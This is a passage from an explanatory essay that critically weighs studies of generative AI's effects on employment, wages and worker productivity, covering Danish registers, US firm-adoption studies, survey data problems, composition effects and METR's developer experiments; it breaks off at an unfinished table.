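Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots may help people enter new occupations by giving them expertise they lack, but acknowledge that newcomers may simply find chatbots more useful. Suppose that 14 of every 100 users have changed occupation since 2022, compared with 10 of every 100 non-users. The figures would be the same whether chatbots had helped four extra people to move or four people who had moved anyway had then started using chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that users were no more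 likely than non-users to switch before 2022, which counts against the idea that users are just people who change occupation more often. But the survey did not record when each person started using a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the chatbot use or the move came first.

The earnings of AI users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. People often change occupation for better pay, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of AI. The comparison should be with non-users who also changed occupation.

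#### Workplaces that encourage chatbots

The researchers then compared workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that do not. Selection looks like a smaller problem in this comparison. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explain only 1.3% of the variation in which firms encourage chatbots, which means that many similar firms have made different choices. These firms could still differ in ways the records don't capture.

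Young Danes' share of jobs in the exposed occupations fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots than at other workplaces. The largest extra fall consistent with the data is a third of a percentage point. Young workers hold about 8% of these jobs, so that would be roughly one in 25 of their positions (0.33 ÷ 8 ≈ 4%). Total hours, hiring and departures did not diverge between the two groups of workplaces either.

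This test compares workplaces where more people use AI with workplaces where fewer do, and has no comparison group without AI. Even where employers took no initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work, compared with 76% where employers encouraged it but did nothing else. If the effect grows in proportion to use, a 2% difference between such workplaces would correspond to a difference of nearly 6% between a workplace where nobody uses chatbots and one where everybody does (2 ÷ 0.35). The bounds on the effect of full adoption are therefore less tight than they look.

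#### What Denmark can say about the United States

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that their findings may extend to the United States, because Danes have taken up chatbots at similar rates and Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American firms. In Denmark, young people's employment declined in exposed occupations, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. The same pattern in American payroll data therefore cannot by itself show that adopting firms cut the jobs.

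American adopters may have behaved differently from Danish ones. The American gap is larger and kept widening after the Danish records end. American employers may also use different tools, or use them more to replace work. In either country, the comparison would miss hiring freezes made in anticipation of AI. To find out whether adopters drove the American decline, researchers have to identify them in American data.

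### American firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, use job advertisements to identify firms that have adopted generative AI. In the May 2026 version, they searched almost 200 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one such advertisement. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so, and these adopters were very different from the other firms.

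| Average, 2015–2025 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Employees in the sample | 546 | 108 |
| Junior share of staff | 41% | 55% |
| Juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |

Adopters had also been adding senior staff faster than other firms since 2015, but their junior employment moved in parallel with other firms' until the end of 2022. It then fell by about 9% relative to non-adopters within six quarters, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Juniors at these firms became less likely to leave.

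The parallel paths before 2023 are reassuring, but the timing of the decline is odd. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first such advertisement before 2023, or roughly 5% of eventual adopters in total. Junior employment at "adopters" began to fall when almost none of them had adopted AI by the study's measure. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI, but a slump among large, technology-heavy employers would produce the same timing.

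They address that in two ways. They compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, allowing for differences between industries in how the two groups fared over time, and again found a relative fall of about 9%. They also tracked junior employment before and after each firm's first advertisement. Relative to other firms, it was flat for the two years before, started to fall about two quarters after, and was 8% lower after two years. This second result is the better evidence that adoption itself matters, but it fits poorly with the anticipation story. If firms had cut junior hiring in early 2023 because they expected AI to do the work, those that first advertised in 2024 should have been shrinking their junior staff beforehand.

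Advertisements are also an imperfect sign of adoption. They miss firms whose existing staff set up the software, which probably makes the estimated effect too small, and they identify only firms that are recruiting.

#### Subsidiaries in 41 countries

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, also infer adoption from advertisements for jobs that involve using generative AI, but they look at the foreign affiliates of adopting companies. They use 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. A subsidiary in Spain, for example, may get AI because its parent company adopted it elsewhere, not because of anything happening in Spain. In that case, the subsidiary's hiring is less likely to have caused the adoption.

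These affiliates reduced the junior share of their workforce compared with similar affiliates of other companies. Most of the change came from growth in senior jobs, not from a fall in junior ones. A headline about a falling junior share could describe either, because the junior share at an affiliate with 60 juniors and 40 seniors would drop from 60% to 50% whether it hired 20 more seniors or cut 20 juniors.

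Parent companies that adopt AI may still differ from those that don't, in ways that affect their affiliates. The American adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data had been expanding their senior staff for years before ChatGPT. If multinational adopters were doing the same worldwide, their affiliates' workforces would become more senior with or without AI. The result therefore depends on how well the comparison affiliates match them on earlier growth in senior staff.

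#### Firms that spend the most on AI

The payments company Ramp has a more direct measure because it can see what its customers buy. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links those payments to workforce records for 21,559 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which the firm spends at least $100 on AI. The "high-intensity" group is the third of adopters that spent the most per employee. That group spent an average of $33.67 per employee a month, compared with $2.78 for the others, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

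Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders grew by 10.2% relative to the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount grew by 12%. The lighter spenders saw no detectable change. Ramp announced the findings under the title *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, which describes only the order of events, but the PYMNTS headline presented AI adoption as the cause of the hiring.

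Adopters were larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought AI. Kharazian and colleagues report this and therefore compare them with firms that adopted later at a similar intensity. The estimated gains are even larger when the comparison is with firms that never adopted, as one would expect if part of the growth would have happened anyway.

Comparing early with late adopters helps only if the date of adoption is unrelated to a firm's plans. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same quarter. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) notes that the most intensive adopters were smaller companies that might have been growing regardless of AI.

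The measure of intensity may add to the problem. It is spending in the first three months divided by the number of employees in the month before adoption. If a firm with 100 employees is about to hire 50 more and buys a $20 monthly licence for all 150, its recorded monthly spending is $30 per employee ($3,000 ÷ 100). An identical firm with no plans to grow would record $20. Some firms may therefore count as heavy spenders because they are about to expand, and their expansion would then be mistaken for an effect of AI. It is unclear how often this happens, but it pushes the result toward the headline.

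#### When the calendar decides

Raymond and Dillon use the timing of contract reviews to address the problem that firms choose when to adopt AI. Large companies can't easily buy new software whenever they like, because lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers must approve it. All the firms in the study already used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code, and went through these approvals at regular contract reviews. The review schedule predates GitHub Copilot, the AI coding assistant that became available to businesses in January 2023. A firm whose review happened to fall early could more easily adopt Copilot early.

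Raymond and Dillon therefore compared firms by the date of their review, whether or not they later bought Copilot. A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month.

That figure averages over many firms whose behaviour the review did not change. Suppose 100 firms of equal size have a review, 20 of them adopt Copilot because of it, and total hiring falls by 5%. If the review affects hiring only through Copilot, the whole fall comes from those 20 firms, so their hiring must have dropped by 25%. Raymond and Dillon apply this kind of calculation to their quarterly data and estimate that Copilot cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39, at firms that adopted it because of the review. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly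 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change.

The assumption that contract reviews affect hiring only through Copilot could fail if firms also use the reviews to cut budgets. But reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals, as we would expect if the assumption holds.

Although hiring fell 29%, total technical headcount did not measurably change in the first year, because departures did not rise and the missing hires amounted to less than 0.2% of an average firm's workforce each quarter. The estimate applies to large companies that a scheduled review prompted to buy one coding tool, and these may respond differently from firms that rushed to get it.

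Both results could be right about their own firms, because Ramp's heavy spenders are mostly smaller firms and the Ramp study counts all their staff. But Raymond and Dillon's study is stronger evidence of cause, because a schedule drawn up before Copilot existed influenced when its firms bought AI, while the firms in Ramp's data chose when to buy it. Raymond and Dillon's study is good evidence that AI reduced the hiring of junior programmers at large companies. It is much less certain whether firms that adopt AI end up with fewer employees overall.

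### Wage premiums for AI skills

Consultancies also publish wage premiums for AI skills, which raise the same question as Krueger's work on computers. PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025) counts a vacancy as an AI job if the advertisement lists at least one AI skill. A wage premium based on that definition compares jobs advertised with AI skills to jobs advertised without them, and the two groups can differ in many other ways.

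Suppose a bank advertises for an analyst with AI skills at $80,000 and a charity advertises for one without them at $60,000. The premium is 33%. If the bank has always paid its analysts $80,000, an analyst at the charity who takes an AI course won't earn more unless she gets a job at the bank. Comparing vacancies in the same occupation would not help, since both are for analysts. Comparing vacancies at the same employer, in the same city and at the same level of seniority would remove more of the difference.

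A reader can also apply the pencil test here. If job advertisements that mention spreadsheets or presentations offer a similar pay premium to those that mention AI, the AI premium probably reflects the kind of job rather than the skill.

In the 1979 German survey, about two-thirds of the workers who had computer skills did not use a computer at work, yet they also earned roughly 14% more than similar workers. DiNardo and Pischke suspected that people who had learned about computers that early were unusually enterprising, and that employers were paying for that trait.

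The most convincing evidence for an AI-skill premium would come from a training course that had more applicants than places and chose among them at random. Researchers could then compare the later pay of everyone who won a place with that of everyone who did not, including people who dropped out or lost their jobs. Without a lottery, they could track workers' pay for several years before and after they learned to use AI, and compare it with that of colleagues in the same jobs whose pay had been rising at the same rate until then. Even then, the premium would depend on how many people had the skill, because employers have little reason to pay extra for something most applicants can do.

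## Whom do the data cover, and what does an average wage hide?

Even a well-matched comparison describes only the people in the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that the ideal source would record every job in the country at short intervals, along with each worker's age and occupation. Denmark's registers come close, but no American source does, so researchers there have to accept less coverage, less frequent data or less detail about workers.

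| Source | Who is in it | Delay | Size | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll processor (ADP) | Staff of client firms | About two months | 3.5 to 5 million workers a month | Clients differ from other firms |
| Monthly household survey (Current Population Survey, CPS) | Whole population, including people without jobs | A few weeks | About 60,000 households | Random swings in small groups |
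| Annual household survey (American Community Survey, ACS) | Whole population | Nine months or more | Much larger than the CPS | Changes in how answers are weighted |
| Government employer records | Most employees | Several months | Most jobs in the country | In the US, industry but no occupation |
| Job adverts | Openings posted online | Days or weeks | Hundreds of millions of adverts | Some adverts never lead to a hire |
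| Online CVs (Revelio) | People with a public profile | Weeks or months | 148 million American workers | Missing or outdated profiles, estimated pay |

The CPS is quick and covers everyone, but it is too small for this subject. In a typical month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. If the number included varied only by chance, a count of 36 would usually be off by about 6 (the square root of 36), or 17%. A real fall of 10% would be too small to distinguish from that variation. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, Chandar, a co-author of the Stanford payroll study, told the journalist Derek Thompson that he had used the CPS a couple of months earlier and come to a different conclusion.

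ADP's data cover many workers, but many of the records lack a job title. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% between November 2022 and June 2026 if the missing titles are filled in from workers' other records, and by 8% if they are not. Both estimates show a fall, but a third of the larger one depends on how the researchers handled missing titles.

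Job adverts show what employers are looking for, but not whom they hire. Generative AI may also have made adverts less informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that it leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. Online CVs record hires, but only for people who keep a profile. Brookings warns of "streetlamp bias", meaning that early conclusions may reflect which topics the available data cover.

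### Payroll records and the census survey

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. The gap was 13.2 percentage points in their sample of ADP's records and 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's ACS. The 95% confidence interval for the ACS figure runs from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point lead.

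The ACS alone doesn't show that AI has had no effect on young workers, because its interval includes a 5-point shortfall. But the interval includes nothing close to 13 points, so chance variation in the survey can't explain the disagreement. The type of worker explains little of it either. ADP's sample contains only full-time employees, and when the researchers restricted the ACS to similar workers, its gap was 1.9 points.

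The breakdown by industry is more informative. The table shows how, in each industry, employment of young full-time employees in the most exposed occupations changed relative to the least exposed, in percentage points.

| Industry | ADP | ACS | 95% interval for the ACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |
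| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |

The two sources almost agree about professional, information and financial services. These industries employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample but only 22% of those in the ACS, so ADP gives more weight to the industries with the widest gap. Using the ACS's mix of industries instead lowers the rough average of the five ADP gaps only from 12.6 to 10.9 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs fell behind in one source and pulled far ahead in the other. ADP may be a poor guide to this sector, since public administration makes up only 1.5% of employment in its sample.

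ADP's sample also overrepresents larger firms and leaves out any that opened, closed or changed payroll provider after January 2021. Employment in this sample grew by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in national payrolls. When the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7%. Neither figure is a good measure of national employment.

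The selection of firms distorts the gap only if it affects exposed and less exposed jobs differently. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap when firms could enter and leave the sample. This makes distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because small new businesses are scarce in ADP's records either way.

In the ACS, changes in survey weights can look like changes in employment. A respondent's weight is the number of people they represent, and the Census Bureau substantially revised its 2024 weights after improving its estimates of immigration. If 100 young cooks answered the survey in both years, but each represented 200 people in 2022 and 180 in 2024, employment of young cooks would seem to fall by 10% even if the actual number hadn't changed.

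The average survey weight fell more for young workers in the least exposed occupations than for those in the most exposed. This reduced the weighted count of the comparison group and made exposed occupations look better. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the gap among full-time employees widened from 1.9 to 4.2 points. In education, health and public administration, exposed occupations' lead dropped from 24.5 to 11.2 points. Unweighted counts aren't reliable either, because some people are more likely than others to answer surveys. These counts also still leave a difference of about 9 points between the two sources.

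The ADP gap is therefore probably larger than the gap in the whole country, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying it to the whole economy. It is unclear how much larger, because the ACS comparison stops in 2024 and the ADP gap had grown to about 20 points by mid-2026. The evidence for a wide gap is much stronger in office-based industries, where it appears in both sources.

### What unemployment by occupation misses

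Household surveys include people without jobs, so they seem well suited to finding workers whom AI has displaced. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, uses one such survey, the Current Population Survey, to compare unemployment rates. Since 2022 the rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth. SIEPR concludes that the labour market is weakening broadly and that AI is not driving the job losses.

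However, official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted under any occupation. In 2024, 647,000 of the 6.76 million unemployed Americans had no work experience, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. A graduate whose last job was waiting tables in college counts as an unemployed waitress.

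In an invented example, exposed and less exposed occupations each have 950 people in work and 50 unemployed, an unemployment rate of 5%. Employers in the exposed occupations usually replace 40 retiring workers with graduates, but this year they hire nobody. Of the 40 graduates left without work, 20 have never had a job and 20 last worked in a café.

| | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
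|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 910 | 50 | 5.2% |
| Less exposed occupations | 950 | 70 | 6.9% |
| No previous job | – | 20 | – |

Unemployment rises far more in the less exposed occupations, even though the exposed employers caused the whole increase. SIEPR's figures are good evidence against a wave of layoffs in exposed occupations, but weak evidence about hiring, where the Stanford team found the decline.

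SIEPR also reports the unemployment rate of recent graduates, whatever their last job. It reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. This figure includes graduates who have never worked, but the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* points out that the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 80 of 100 graduates have jobs, 5 are looking and 15 are not, the rate is 5.9% (5 ÷ 85). If 5 of those 15 start looking, it rises to 11.1% (10 ÷ 90) without anyone losing a job. The share of graduates in work stays at 80%, but that share falls when more graduates go on to further study.

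### How average pay rises when nobody gets a raise

Average pay changes when the people being averaged change. Suppose a firm employs 50 juniors on $60,000 and 50 seniors on $120,000, so that average pay is $90,000. It stops replacing juniors who leave, and their number falls to 30. The average is now

(30 × $60,000 + 50 × $120,000) ÷ 80 = $97,500.

Average pay has risen by 8.3% even though nobody has had a raise. Economists call this a composition effect, which means that the average changed because the group of people being counted changed, not because anyone's pay did.

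A composition effect can also hide a pay cut. If the same firm cut everyone's salary by 5%, the average would be $92,625, still higher than at the start. It can also make pay appear to fall when no one's salary has changed. If the firm had doubled its juniors to 100 and left salaries alone, average pay would have dropped to $80,000, and a headline could have reported an 11% fall in wages even though the firm was adding jobs.

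This is a serious risk in research on AI, because several studies have found that employers are hiring fewer juniors. Researchers can reduce it by following people who stay in the same firm, or by looking only at the starting pay of new hires. But the first method leaves out anyone who lost a job. The second can mislead because a firm that hires fewer graduates can pick more skilled ones, and their higher pay may hide a fall in what the firm offers for a given level of skill.

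### Has AI lowered pay?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, and not only among the young. Starting pay for young new hires had no obvious relationship with exposure, while starting pay for older hires rose modestly faster in exposed occupations. The researchers conclude that employers have adjusted the number of young people they employ rather than base pay.

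Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and company shares, which matter most in many well-paid occupations that are highly exposed to AI. If a software firm keeps an engineer's salary at $120,000 but cuts her annual share award from $40,000 to $20,000, her total pay falls by 12.5%, but ADP's measure shows no change. Employers are also often reluctant to cut pay, even for new hires, so weaker demand for workers may show up first as fewer jobs. Flat base pay is therefore only limited evidence that AI has not affected earnings.

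*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) used records that Revelio had built from the online profiles of 138 million American workers. It found that after ChatGPT's release, starting pay in new positions fell by 4.5% at firms with workforces more exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth of firms.

That first version's wage result could have reflected a composition effect. Azar and colleagues also found that the more exposed firms had begun hiring less educated people into junior and mid-level positions. A firm that hires school-leavers instead of graduates will pay less on average even if the going rate for each has not changed. Many of the wages were also predictions that Revelio had made with a model from other information, rather than recorded pay.

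The August revision, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (2026), uses a more careful design, covering office-based service industries and comparing occupations within the same industry or firm. The table shows how far pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell relative to pay in one at the 10th.

| Measure of pay | Source | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly pay, 2025 | Official wage survey | 4.9% |
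| Pay stated in job adverts, 2026 | Revelio | 8.7% |
| Starting pay in new positions, 2026 | Revelio, partly estimated | 10.8% |

Like the employment gaps, these figures are relative, so they don't show that anyone's pay went down. IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025), a summary from the business school where Azar and Giné work, reports that wages "in highly exposed sectors fell 4.9%". This wording presents a relative difference as an absolute fall, and it refers to sectors although the study compared occupations within the same industry.

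Azar and colleagues tested directly whether changes in who was hired explained the fall in starting pay. When they accounted for new workers' sex, race, education and experience, the estimated fall shrank by only about a twentieth. The first version's problem with education therefore doesn't explain the result, at least as far as online profiles record education. Azar and colleagues argue that adverts and starting pay show larger falls because they respond to the market faster than existing workers' pay does.

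The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the official survey, the average fall since ChatGPT's release is 4.6% with the researchers' preferred weights, which make more and less exposed occupations more comparable. The fall is about 1% without those weights and about 7% with another version of them. The estimate for starting pay still relies on Revelio's model. Average pay in job adverts doesn't rely on that model, but it covers only employers who publish pay, so it can change when different employers start publishing it.

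The starting-pay result also conflicts with the payroll records. In Revelio's data, the largest estimated fall was among people over 40 in junior positions. In ADP's data, older hires in exposed occupations did slightly better than others. The studies cover different industries and make different comparisons, so they could both be right. But ADP records the salaries that firms pay, and the 10.8% figure is the least reliable of the three. Relative pay in exposed office occupations has probably fallen, but nobody has established by how much.

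The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* (August 2026) reports that the investment firm Apollo matched records of Claude use to official labour statistics for 321 of roughly 800 occupations. Apollo's most dramatic figure, a 24.3% pay gap for service workers, came from a small subsample that the firm said to treat with caution. Average pay for a whole occupation also can't show whether workers' pay was cut or different people now hold the jobs.

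### Why automation can raise or lower pay

Even a perfect measure of pay might show no overall effect if AI raised wages in some exposed occupations and lowered them in others. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain how this could happen. Most jobs combine tasks that need different amounts of training. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise and fewer people are qualified to do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls and employment rises.

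Their main example is two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and were left with problems that needed specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their job, which included checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and were left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Hourly pay in the table is adjusted for inflation.

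| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, jobs | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, jobs | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

To see whether this held more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and tracked pay and employment in 303 occupations. They rated a task as more expert if its description used uncommon words specific to a field. In occupations that lost inexpert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment tended to fall, while occupations that lost expert tasks tended to show the opposite. Occupations that lost tasks overall also tended to lose jobs, whatever the level of expertise.

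There are other ways to read the accounting figures. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment could have fallen because more productive clerks had met all the demand for their work. Average pay also rises when the least skilled clerks leave, so some of the 39% could reflect who remained rather than higher pay for the same worker's skills.

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the argument to AI. An exposure score counts the tasks AI could speed up without distinguishing expert tasks from the rest, so it would have treated the two kinds of clerk alike. If AI raised pay by 10% in half of all exposed occupations and cut it by 10% in the other half, a study that averaged them would find no average change in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that they may have found so little change in base pay because effects like these offset each other or because wages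 adjust slowly.

The theory also makes a change in pay hard to interpret without employment figures. Accounting clerks' pay rose while half a million of their jobs disappeared, and inventory clerks' pay fell while their number grew by almost a million. The first version of the study by Azar and colleagues found a pattern like the inventory clerks'. Exposed firms hired a larger share of their new staff into mid-level positions, and for those positions they asked for less education and paid less. AI may have taken over the expert part of that work and opened it to more people. To find out, researchers would need to know which tasks AI took over and compare the pay of equally qualified people before and after.

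## Can an experiment on tasks be extended to jobs?

Experiments provide some of the most reliable findings on AI and work, but headlines often present results about tasks as results about jobs. If AI cuts the time a task takes by 40%, employers won't necessarily need 40% fewer people.

### What random assignment secures

Random assignment removes the selection that distorts comparisons between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. Because the assignment doesn't depend on a worker's ability or a task's difficulty, any difference in speed comes from AI or from chance.

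The result still applies only to the people who took part, the tasks they did, the tools they had and the outcome the researchers measured. It also leaves out how employers would respond. If 200 volunteers write press releases faster in an online experiment, no firm cuts its prices, wins new customers or lays anyone off as a result.

### Writing and customer support

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and randomly offered half of them ChatGPT. Average time fell by 40%, and the quality of the writing, as rated by other professionals, rose by 18%.

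The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT and short, self-contained tasks. In an office, the writer of a report may also need to know the client, find the figures and answer for mistakes. In their review of such experiments, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that some gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", where people hand in the AI's text unchanged. If so, the experiment mostly measures how well the AI writes rather than how much faster a person works with its help.

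*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company was introducing an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little.

This study uses a form of difference-in-differences, though it is easy to mistake for a randomized trial. The company gave the assistant to agents at different times, but not in random order, and the researchers compared agents who had it with those still waiting. If managers had started with teams that were already improving, the estimate would be too high. But unlike the writing experiment, the study covers real customers and ordinary working days.

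Larger gains for beginners don't necessarily lead employers to hire more of them. A support centre whose beginners now perform almost as well as its veterans could hire more beginners to save on wages, or it could stop hiring because its existing staff can handle all the calls. Beginners may also not gain the most in complex tasks, where del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found mixed evidence on who benefits most from AI.

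### Sixteen experienced developers

The best-known experiment with a negative result comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code is public. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. They listed 246 real tasks that took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

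Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with 246 tasks they can still differ by chance. Becker and colleagues corrected for the difference in difficulty using forecasts of each task's length that the developers had made before the tasks were assigned.

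The developers' own impressions were wrong. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' error was specific to AI, since their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

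The choice of outcome measure also mattered. For tasks of the same forecast length, developers wrote 47% more lines of code when they could use AI. A researcher who measured productivity in lines of code would have reported a large gain from the same experiment. Becker and colleagues note that earlier field studies, which found gains of 14% to 51%, used measures such as lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise these measures without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

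There is some evidence that the developers slowed down because they knew their projects too well for AI to add much. They slowed down more on the tasks they were most familiar with. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, programmers who built a simple web server from scratch were 56% faster with AI. Both results can be right, because building the server needed no knowledge of an existing project. The evidence is weaker for another common explanation, that the developers were new to AI. Rogelberg (2026), in *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, a Fortune article, says the tools were "brand new" to them, but 93% had used language models before and 44% had used Cursor, and the slowdown was similar among those who had.

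### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

| | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
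| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, noticed online posts claiming that the new trial had found an 18% productivity boost. The −18% applies only to the ten returning developers, and both of the new intervals include zero. It is also a change in time per task, so even if it were well established, it would mean that developers got 22% more done per hour (1 ÷ 0.82), not 18%.

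The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI. More of them refused to take part than before because they would have had to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people.

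Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, four of them would take two hours each and the other six would take nine, cutting the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only those six, the trial will find a saving of 10%. The random draw still works, so 10% is correct for the six tasks, but it understates the 38% saving across the developer's whole job.

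Other problems affected the comparison inside the trial. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest without AI, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Some did better or more thorough work with AI than without it, or the reverse, which a comparison of times would not show.

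METR concludes that the estimates are probably lower bounds, and that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The conclusion about lower bounds assumes that the developers correctly judged which tasks AI would speed up, but in the first trial they were wrong about whether it sped them up at all.

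*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, gives some support to their judgement. It estimates a time saving of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that this missing half resembled the most favourable part of the data, which gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to lean towards a large effect, so the 20% only indicates roughly how much the missing tasks could matter.

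### Later attempts to measure the gain

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

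Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and judged both claims exaggerated.

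METR (2026) used 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, and the researcher compared that with the time staff had spent. For seven people, the estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent. METR treats these ratios as soft upper limits on the true gain, partly because staff used the agent only where they expected it to help. The person who ran the most agents at once had the highest ratio. Trials that give people one task at a time may miss gains from running several agents at once.

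The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the experiment had no group without AI, so it measures the progress from one model to the next, not the total effect of AI. It also used only one technical task.

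### From a faster task to the whole economy

Suppose an experiment finds that AI cuts the time it takes to write a report by 40%. The invented example below shows what that saving could amount to across a workforce.

| Step | Assumption | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|
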